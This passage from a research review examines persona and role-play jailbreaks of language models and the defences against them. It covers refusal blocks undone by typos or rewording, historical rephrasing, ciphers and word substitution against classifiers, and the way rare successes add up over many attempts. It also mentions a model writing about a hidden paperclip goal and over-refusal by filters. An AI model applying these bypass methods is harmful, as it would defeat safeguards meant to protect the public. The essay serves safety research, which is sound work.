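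Scores from different studies may also not be comparable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) prints a version of the StrongREJECT instructions under which the grader should choose the higher rating when in doubt. The instructions Souly and colleagues first published did not include this rule, which would tend to bring back some of the generous grading they were trying to remove.

### Opinions and instructions

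Shah and colleagues' results suggested that a persona can supply the attitude for a hateful post more easily than the knowledge for a crime. A hateful post depends partly on its tone, so Souly and colleagues' grader makes an exception to its rule about disclaimers. It gives propaganda a lower score if there is a warning in the middle, because the warning makes the propaganda less convincing.

Instructions for making a weapon have to be correct to work, and a menacing tone doesn't make them more accurate. A single wrong step can make them fail. If a procedure has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole procedure will be right only about 35% of the time. A grader without the relevant expertise could easily miss the mistake.

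The gap between how well jailbreaks elicit prejudice and how well they elicit help with crime may be wider than Shah and colleagues' success rates show. A bigoted answer that counts as a success has probably done what the user wanted, but a successful answer about malware may contain code that doesn't run. Bigots can easily write their own posts, though, so a model mainly adds volume and polish. Technical help could give someone an ability they did not have, but the evidence about personas is weakest for that kind of answer.

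### Whether jailbreaks make models less able

A jailbreak might get a model to answer but make the answer worse. This is hard to measure on an ordinary chatbot, because a low score could come from full or partial refusal as well as from inability. Souly and colleagues therefore tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, an "uncensored" open model that answers harmful questions without a jailbreak. They also tested GPT-4o with the jailbreaks applied to harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse.

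In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. In an earlier version of the exam test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to as low as 35%, depending on the jailbreak. Souly and colleagues noticed this particularly with attacks that disguise the request in an unusual encoding, which gives the model extra work. The trend across all 37 jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that assigning a character makes a model less capable.

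Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have a definite right answer. They took multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and problems in mathematics, and made models refuse them. They did this with a standing instruction, with further training, or by rewording the problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The "tax" is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

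jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy)/normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. Nikolić and colleagues also had to rule out that the strange subject matter of the reworded problems was confusing the model. They made a second version about harmless oddities such as unicorns, kept only the problems that the model could solve in that version, and used that version as the baseline.

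The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. With PAIR, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave it solving about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR reduced the model's accuracy by more than 80%, and translating the question into another language reduced it by more than 40%. Many-shot jailbreaking caused very little loss. Adding an instruction to answer the forbidden questions caused none, so the model still had the ability and a suitable prompt could elicit it.

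PAIR is the only one of these attacks known to use role-play, but it doesn't isolate the effect of role-play because it also uses emotional manipulation and rewrites the question. Changing a single number could spoil a mathematics problem. Nikolić and colleagues also ran a version of PAIR with instructions to change only the surrounding context, but the 91% is for the ordinary version. They did not test any handwritten persona prompt such as DAN.

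PAIR most likely did so well in Souly and colleagues' test and so badly in this one because a question about, say, fraud has many acceptable answers and can still get one after some rewording, while a mathematics problem has only one answer. Souly and colleagues' grader also scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and wrong answers can be both.

### The loss in newer models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no smaller for larger models, but they compared versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024. Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards. To imitate a determined attacker, the researchers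 combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result.

This table gives the accuracy of four models on two of the five sets, averaged over all the jailbreaks:

| Model | Graduate-level science, normal | Graduate-level science, jailbroken | Biosecurity knowledge, normal | Biosecurity knowledge, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
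| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Across all five sets, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. These averages probably overstate how much role-play reduces accuracy, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks were ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The other nine included role-play, false claims about the setting and strings found by search. Models other than Haiku generally lost less than 10% with these nine. One of those that reduced accuracy more was an invented government biosecurity drill, which resembles the professional scenarios that Chowdhury and colleagues tested. Some of the later models lost 10% to 14% with it.

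The ability that remains also matters more than the percentage lost. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. If the trend has continued, the more capable Claude models released since would lose even less.

Among the nine jailbreaks without ciphers, those that added more length to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more (the correlation was 0.72). The mixture model implies that a jailbreak should supply more evidence about its character, but a longer description may make the character less accurate as well as more willing to answer. Nine jailbreaks are too few to be sure of this, and they differed in much more than length.

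Jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that need reasoning than on those that need only recall. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% for graduate-level science and 12.0% for biosecurity knowledge. The loss was larger still when a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work. Nine jailbreaks made it lose an average of 40% of its normal score. Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary because they adapted the jailbreaks to the agent themselves, and a better adaptation might lower the score less.

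All of these results are for one company's models. The questions were harmless, so the models had no refusal to overcome. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar for dangerous questions. StrongREJECT has the opposite limitation, since its questions are forbidden but easy. Zhu and colleagues also did not test PAIR or any other attack in which a model rewrites each question, so they did not show that the largest losses Nikolić and colleagues found have disappeared.

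With those reservations, it is no longer safe to assume that a role-play jailbreak gets only poor answers from a leading model. A small loss in accuracy is also slight evidence against the idea that the model is writing as somebody else. If a prompt had replaced the Assistant with a rare human author, accuracy should have moved towards that author's, and very few people could score 87% on graduate-level questions across several sciences.

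### What an ignorant character knows

Suppose a user asks a model to play a petty criminal who never studied chemistry, then asks him a question that only a chemist could answer. A faithful imitation would give a vague or wrong answer, but the model might instead answer with everything it knows and change only the voice.

If the model imitates a character faithfully, the character's ignorance limits the harm. If it draws on all its knowledge instead, the user gets a criminal's willingness together with a chemist's training, which may not be combined in any single author in the training text. The amplification argument would then be wrong about where the answer comes from, and the answer would be more dangerous than the argument implies.

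Most studies of how roles affect ability have used harmless tasks. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) assigned 162 personas to seven models and asked them about subjects such as mathematics and history, as well as beliefs and values. For comparison, they used 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". The results varied more between personas than between rewordings, so the personas had an effect beyond that of wording.

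Giving the model a more expert character does not reliably make it more expert. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. Making the character better educated or more specialised sometimes helped, but the effect was inconsistent and often negligible. Irrelevant details about the character could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (2024) also treats role-play prompts as able to improve or damage a model's reasoning.

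If a persona gave a model the character's knowledge, the character's education and specialisation should have had large and regular effects. The sensitivity to irrelevant details suggests that a persona often disrupts a model's performance in ways that have little to do with what the character would know. A long description of a criminal in a jailbreak might therefore make the answer worse, even if the criminal is supposed to be an expert.

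The closest experiment to the case of the ignorant criminal is in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), which tested whether characters use information they could not have. Zhang wrote 480 scenes in which, for example, somebody says something out of a character's hearing. Each scene had a second version that differed only in the hidden fact, which let Zhang subtract lucky guesses.

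Across 11 open models, characters used things said in a language they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For things they could not hear, the figure was 72 points. Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived, but did not keep to that limit when writing the character's lines. Letting the models reason first rarely helped. The problem was nearly as bad when they wrote the line as the scene's author instead of playing the part.

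Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. But for two of them, changing the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate from near zero to 13% and 21%. So the best models can usually play an ignorant character when the prompt is clear, though small open models mostly can't.

Zhang's hidden facts were in the prompt, where a model could copy them, whereas knowledge of chemistry comes from training and might be easier or harder to withhold. Shetty and colleagues' drunk personas were especially likely to help with malware. Their results suggest that models do not withhold knowledge from training very consistently, although the grader accepted almost any related help.

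This uncertainty hardly matters for a user who wants dangerous instructions, because he has no reason to choose an ignorant character. He can ask for an expert, or for a professional of the kind Chowdhury and colleagues used. An expert persona probably won't add to the model's knowledge, but it won't lead the model to imitate ignorance either. The quality of the answer then depends mainly on the model's existing knowledge, so the same persona jailbreak becomes more dangerous as models improve.

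### How rare answers add up

Low success rates can still add up to a serious risk when many people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation probability as the chance that sending a particular query once produces a particular kind of answer. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will probably seem to fail if a tester tries it only ten times.

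If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one query fails, so the product is the chance that they all fail. Suppose that every query has a probability of one in a million:

| Queries | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
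| 10 million | 99.995% |

The rate in this example stays at one in a million because no user has found a good prompt, and only the number of attempts grows. The stronger claim in the amplification argument is that users can raise the rate itself. The two effects combine, so a user who finds a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300.

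Queries differ greatly in their elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk tends to come from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to predict the highest probability in a large set of queries from the highest ones in a small set. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the most dangerous queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extended it to the large set.

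They tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also found the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work. A developer who tests a few hundred persona prompts and sees only refusals could therefore expect some harmful answers after release.

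The experiment probably underestimates what determined users can do, because the queries did not adapt to the model's replies. It may overestimate the danger in another respect, because Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, and a reply can contain the right keyword without giving usable instructions.

Repeating a request also helps a user get past refusals much more than it helps him get past mistakes. If a model can give a working procedure but refuses 99 times in a hundred, a patient user will get it, because he can see which replies are refusals. If the model always answers but is right only once in a hundred, he needs expertise or testing to find the one procedure that works.

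## What the patches and defences changed

A defence against persona jailbreaks can test the amplification argument by removing something the argument depends on. If the jailbreaks then stop working, the argument gains support, and if they still work, it loses some. Several popular defences remove nothing the argument depends on, so their results are only weak evidence for or against it.

### Blocking known prompts

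The simplest defence is to recognise and refuse known jailbreaks. OpenAI apparently did this to the DAN prompts in November 2023, but adding typos to the prompts undid much of the effect. This defence disrupts none of the four steps. The model still gives the same weight to any harmful authors it may have learned, and the user only needs a different prompt.

Rewording restores the attack because the block responds to wording, or to whatever the blocked examples have in common, while the model responds mostly to meaning. If a prompt contains ten phrases and each can be put in three ways, there are 59,049 versions, and a developer who blocks a thousand of them leaves more than 58,000. Each version would keep both the character and the instructions not to refuse, so rewording should work whichever explanation of DAN is correct.

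Newer blocks cover whole techniques. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Anthropic added a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories, here permitted and forbidden) to its model Fable 5. In over 99% of cases, it blocks a jailbreak technique that had led the US government to impose export controls. Typos alone are unlikely to get past a block like this, but the figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to stop.

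Developers' tests can have the same limitation. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted StrongREJECT by inserting known jailbreaks into the test requests. A model could score well on this test by following its rules in general, or just by recognising the known jailbreaks.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Claude models were particularly vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. A successful rewording can therefore be quite ordinary, since such a question contains no villain and would most likely come from a history student.

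### Training a model to keep its rules in any role

A more ambitious defence is to teach the model that its rules apply whatever character it is playing. OpenAI made an early attempt in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues published in April 2024. They ranked instructions by where they came from, with the developer's first, the user's second, and text from web pages and tools last. They trained GPT-3.5 to ignore instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. The training examples included no jailbreaks, but the model's resistance to them still rose by more than 30%. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

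This defence targets the second step, in which a prompt shifts the model towards a harmful author. In the mixture model, a sentence is the same evidence whether the developer or the user wrote it, so a developer's prompt only increases the amount of text the user needs, as Wolf and colleagues showed. The hierarchy trains the model to give the user's sentences less influence over how the Assistant behaves. If it worked perfectly, no amount of text from the user would be enough to shift the Assistant towards a harmful author.

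The partial success fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives particularly well. The training examples taught the model which instructions to follow when two conflict, and that carried over to jailbreaks. If DAN had worked mainly by evoking a harmful author, it is less obvious why this training should have helped. However, the training might have made the Assistant persona sturdier in general, so the result does not rule out the harmful-author explanation.

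In December 2024, *Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, described how OpenAI had trained its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules. The models learned to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before answering. This made them harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. One of these models, o1, resisted all three fixed prompts in Tseng and colleagues' table, but not the program that kept rewriting its prompts. So the training seems to have stopped the prompts people could copy, but it left the fourth step, the search for a new prompt, largely intact.

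Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning mode gave little protection against role-play wrappers. What the developer trains the model to reason about presumably matters more.

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved from refusal training to a method called safe completion. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then comply or decline. In safe completion, OpenAI scores the answer instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. Training should then penalise a correct recipe for a poison whether the model gives it in the voice of a chemist or a character in a novel.

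Safe completion is better aimed at the mechanism that Chowdhury and colleagues' results point to. If many harmful answers come from the ordinary part of the model, which writes briefings and thrillers, a developer has to make that part more careful as well as suppress villainous personas.

The reported gains were modest, though. SC World's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* notes that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 handled malicious prompts more safely than o3, which had received refusal training. But GPT-5 did only about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on the StrongREJECT jailbreak test, and several groups of researchers reported jailbreaking it soon after its release.

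### Results for the models of late 2026

OpenAI credits new training techniques for a much larger improvement in GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks aimed at computer crime, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra also resisted jailbreaks better over longer runs of work.

That reduces the odds by a factor of about 7.5, or two nats. If a lower prior weight for harmful authors were the whole explanation, a user could make up the difference with less than half a sentence more, assuming five nats per sentence as in the earlier worked example. A defence that weak would probably have failed against prompts that people had written to succeed. It seems more likely that the training also changed how the model responds to jailbreak text, though OpenAI has not published the prompts needed to check this.

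The improvement did not last without further work. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse.

Outside testers saw a similar change in biology refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. With OpenAI's external biology filters off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening, although earlier test versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request on the task, even with the filters off. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

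OpenAI is unlikely to have removed a class of authors from the model's training text in a week. It seems a developer can switch refusal on, or lose it by accident, with little change to what the model has learned about people or biology. This agrees with the third step, in which post-training suppresses without removing. But SecureBio got help by asking directly, without a persona, so the result reflects the model's willingness to answer and doesn't show which character was answering.

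Anthropic's results have also gone up and down. In the system card for the previous generation, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The safety instructions used on Anthropic's website improved its behaviour, which shows that conditioning can also work in the developer's favour. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards.

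In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi noticed that some of the current generation's safety scores had slipped, though most were still very high. He suspects the model is often right where the scoring rules mark it wrong.

None of these figures measures role-play separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides its jailbreak tests into fixed prompts and conversations of several turns, but doesn't report personas or fiction separately. The best recent figure for fixed templates that include role-play is still the 0.2% or less in the red-team study of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer could help test the amplification argument by publishing results for the same requests with a villain, with a harmless character and with no character.

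### Removing an evil persona

All the defences so far leave the harmful characters in the model. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove one. They were thinking of open models, where anyone who downloads the model can switch off the filters and steering around it, but a change to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) is harder to undo.

Their goal is to make the persona inaccessible, meaning that for every combination of an instruction that asks for it and a question that gives it a chance to show, the model's answers express it on average no more strongly than some small tolerance ε. The model may still be able to describe what an evil person is like, but it should no longer act as one when told to.

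The researchers used five personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite, apathetic and prone to making things up. Each had a desirable opposite. The opposite of evil, for example, was humane and helpful to others. They asked a model the same questions under instructions to adopt each persona and under instructions to adopt its opposite, and kept 400 pairs of answers in which each persona came through clearly.

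Standard methods for making a model forget information did poorly. One of them made Llama 3.1 8B much less likely to repeat its old rude answers word for word, but its new answers were nearly as rude. Suppressing particular answers has the same problem as blocking particular prompts, because a model can express the same persona in any number of sentences. Two other methods seemed to remove most of the rudeness, but they left the model so incoherent that the grader could score only 19 of 250 answers for rudeness in one case and three in the other.

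Li and colleagues' own method, PACE, edits the internal state that the instruction produces. It starts with a persona vector for evil and measures how far the state lies along that vector just before the model begins to answer. Call this s(evil) under the evil instruction and s(humane) under the humane one. Training reduces the penalty

max(s(evil) − s(humane) + m, 0)

where m is a safety margin. If s(evil) is 7, s(humane) is 2 and m is 1, the penalty is 6. It reaches zero once training has brought s(evil) down to 1, so the model gains nothing by going further. A second penalty keeps the rest of the internal state pointing the same way as it does under the humane instruction, which gives the model a sensible answer to fall back on. When the researchers tried to remove sycophancy from one model with only one of the two penalties, most of it remained.

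They tested the edited models with new questions and new wordings of the instruction. This table shows the results for evil. Their scale is reversed here, so 0 means no sign of evil and 100 means evil dominated every answer. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Model | Evil before | Evil after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 66.1 |
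| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.6 | 2.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.1 | 2.2 | 74.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.3 | 0.9 | 70.0 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.9 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 0.3 | 72.1 | 70.9 |

The second column shows that, before any unlearning, Qwen3.8 27B barely complied when told to be evil, while the two Gemma models did. When told to be impolite, all six models scored between 77.5 and 100. Post-training had evidently suppressed evil more than rudeness, and by very different amounts in different models. The researchers also had trouble collecting evil answers. Even with extra instructions for most of the models, only 24% to 75% of the candidate pairs passed their checks, compared with at least 86% for the other personas in all but one case. These results fairly directly support the third step, at least for malice.

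The edit still mostly suppressed the evil persona when the prompts were worded differently. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 50 new questions and five new instructions that had played no part in the editing, and the evil score fell from 50.5 before the edit to 0. It never rose above 2 in five-turn conversations. When another model attacked each question up to five times, revising its wording after each reply, the evil score was 8.5, counting the worst answer to each question. The attack worked better on two of the other personas, raising the score for sycophancy from 0.5 to 24.5 and the score for making things up from 9.5 to 29.5.

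This fits the amplification argument's fourth prediction, that removing an author should still work when someone rewords a blocked prompt to get around the block. Performance losses were moderate on average but uneven. Removing the evil persona from Gemma 4 12B lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by nearly 14 percentage points.

The experiment is less conclusive than it looks in the table, because every test prompt told the model to be evil. No test conditioned the edited model in the strict sense, by giving it an evil person's writing to continue or a long series of evil sample answers. PACE acts on the state that an instruction to be evil produces, so it may have blocked one way of eliciting the character without removing the character from the model. The attacking model was also forbidden to turn the task into describing a character, which ruled out most fictional framing.

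Li and colleagues scored how evil the answers were but did not test whether the edited models would help with a crime. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, a respectable analyst was enough to get harmful answers. A model that can no longer be evil might answer that analyst as before. Repeating those experiments on an edited model would be one of the most useful tests of the argument. The method is fast enough to make this practical, since one pass over the 400 pairs took about 30 seconds on a single processor.

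### Changing the training text

Unlearning tries to remove a character after the model has learned it. Developers can also intervene earlier by changing the training data. They might remove text by harmful authors, remove dangerous knowledge, or add better examples of how an AI system behaves. Researchers have tried versions of all three, with rather different results.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) is the main experiment on dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions in that area but about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The effect of the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more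 than earlier defences had survived.

A persona prompt can do little against this defence, because the model cannot recite a procedure it never learned, whether it is playing a villain or the Assistant. But this also means the result does not show that harmful authors matter. The filter selected text by its subject, and most people who write about dangerous viruses are scientists and doctors. If the danger comes from their papers, a model trained on them could become dangerous without any rare harmful author, given a prompt that gets past the refusal.

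O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, such as the results of a search. Filtering also suits subjects that have a definite body of specialist text. It would be much harder to filter out everything a model needs to write a fraudulent email, since that takes little more than ordinary English and some idea of what people trust.

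In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, but varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse in test scenarios. More text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not erase them.

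The persona selection model predicts this. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on text stating, in many different ways, that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. They also report that Claude Opus 4, when made to continue a sentence about hiding its secret goal, wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the model is very unlikely to have learned it in post-training. They therefore recommend adding examples of good AI characters to the training text.

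Tice and colleagues changed what the model expects of an AI assistant, but not what it expects of human criminals. Many jailbreaks seem to work by suggesting an assistant who complies with everything, so text about steadfast assistants could plausibly make them harder. That would be a defence against a bad version of the Assistant, and it would support a different argument from the amplification argument, which is about rare human authors. The study measured the model's conduct in scenarios, so the effect on jailbreaks is still a guess.

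*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) complicates the case for deleting harmful authors from the training data, a remedy the amplification argument seems to support. The researchers trained small models, of about a billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text at first, but steering then removed the toxicity more easily and with less damage to the models' other abilities. After steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none.

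Their explanation is that a model with few examples of toxic writing represents toxicity poorly and mixes it with other concepts. With more examples, it develops a cleaner direction for toxicity, which researchers can subtract. If this is right, a developer who removes every harmful author from the training data also loses the means of recognising and suppressing similar writing later. PACE also depends on such a direction, so it might work less well on a model trained without any harmful text.

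The finding is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. Toxicity is an attitude, and abusive people are common enough online that a filter would miss many of them. A model can learn to recognise abuse and avoid it. Instructions for a weapon are harmful because of what they contain, and a model gains little safety from learning them well. Together, the two studies suggest removing specialist dangerous knowledge from the training data and being more cautious about removing text by abusive people.

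*The Rise of Darkness*, however, found that Llama 3 8B became less safe when trained on more dialogue by villains, with no later attempt to steer it away from villainy. The advantage that Li, Chen and colleagues found also exists only if the developer applies steering and keeps it in place. Someone who downloads an open model can turn steering off and be left with the more toxic version.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

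A separate classifier can read the user's prompt and the model's answer and stop the conversation if either is dangerous. This changes none of the four steps, so the model may write as harmfully as before, but the user doesn't receive the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, described Anthropic's first large system of this kind in early 2025. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate many examples of each, some of them disguised. They trained one classifier on these examples to check prompts, and another to check answers as the model produced them and stop forbidden ones partway through.

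In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get Claude to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons despite the classifiers. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on every question. Successful techniques included role-play, ciphers and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

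Those substitute words worked because a classifier that reads only the answer may not detect the answer's subject. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026), therefore judges each answer together with the conversation before it. To save money, a cheap first check screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more expensive check. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as a single large classifier that reads the whole exchange. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attempts.

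Part of the new system reads the model's internal state instead of its text. OpenAI added classifiers of this type for computer crime with GPT-5.6. They look well suited to role-play, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that a harmful request still registers as harmful inside the model even when a wrapper has weakened the refusal. A classifier could act on that signal when the model does not. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on kinds of attack they had not been trained on, which is some reason for caution. But those probes were built to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, which may be harder than telling whether a request is dangerous.

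Anthropic's current models show that a filter can prevent harm without removing the underlying ability. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and computer security and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Both versions have the same ability to imitate harmful authors. A low jailbreak success rate against Fable is therefore good for the public, but it is almost no evidence against the amplification argument.

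A filter limits the argument's practical conclusion, that anyone can get the harmful output on demand. It also makes a working prompt harder to find, because the text has to get past both the model and the classifiers, and a company can notice an account that keeps triggering them. OpenAI says it applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it considers risky. These safeguards don't apply to an open model, which users can run without any classifier.

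### The cost to fiction and role-play

Most people who ask a chatbot to play a villain want a story or a game, so any defence that treats the persona as the danger will mainly affect them. If one such request in 10,000 were an attempted jailbreak, a detector that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about a hundred harmless requests for every jailbreak it caught. Shen and colleagues' collection suggests that real jailbreaks would be hard to detect, since most of those in it were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories.

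Current filters avoid much of this problem by looking for dangerous subjects instead of characters. They have caused more trouble for scientists and engineers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, and that it was labelling science questions as computer security or biology. Anthropic has since loosened the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, while Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. As with Fable 5, an older Claude model can answer a blocked request instead.

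A novel about a murderer should rarely set off a filter for biological weapons. A thriller about a laboratory might, but it can usually do without the correct temperatures and quantities. Safe completion therefore suits fiction, at least in principle. The model can write the scene and the chemist's menacing speech but leave the chemistry vague, whereas refusal training might have led it to reject the whole request because of the subject. Activation capping had a similar effect in the one conversation Lu and colleagues followed, where Qwen kept playing the corrupt broker but would not help with a fake passport.

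Persona unlearning threatens fiction more than the other defences do. Li and colleagues checked that their edited models could still be humane and answer questions well, but not whether they could write a convincing murderer or play one in a game. In principle they might, since the method is supposed to leave the model's knowledge of evil people alone. But a user who asks for a villain in a role-playing game gives almost the same instruction that PACE trains the model to disregard. Yi and colleagues found that leading models already play villains less faithfully than heroes, and an edit like this could easily widen that gap.

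How much that loss would improve safety depends on how jailbreaks work. If they need an evil character, some readers and players might accept duller villains for the sake of safer models. But if a military analyst or a fan-fiction narrator works just as well, the developer will have made villains duller and still have to deal with the jailbreaks.
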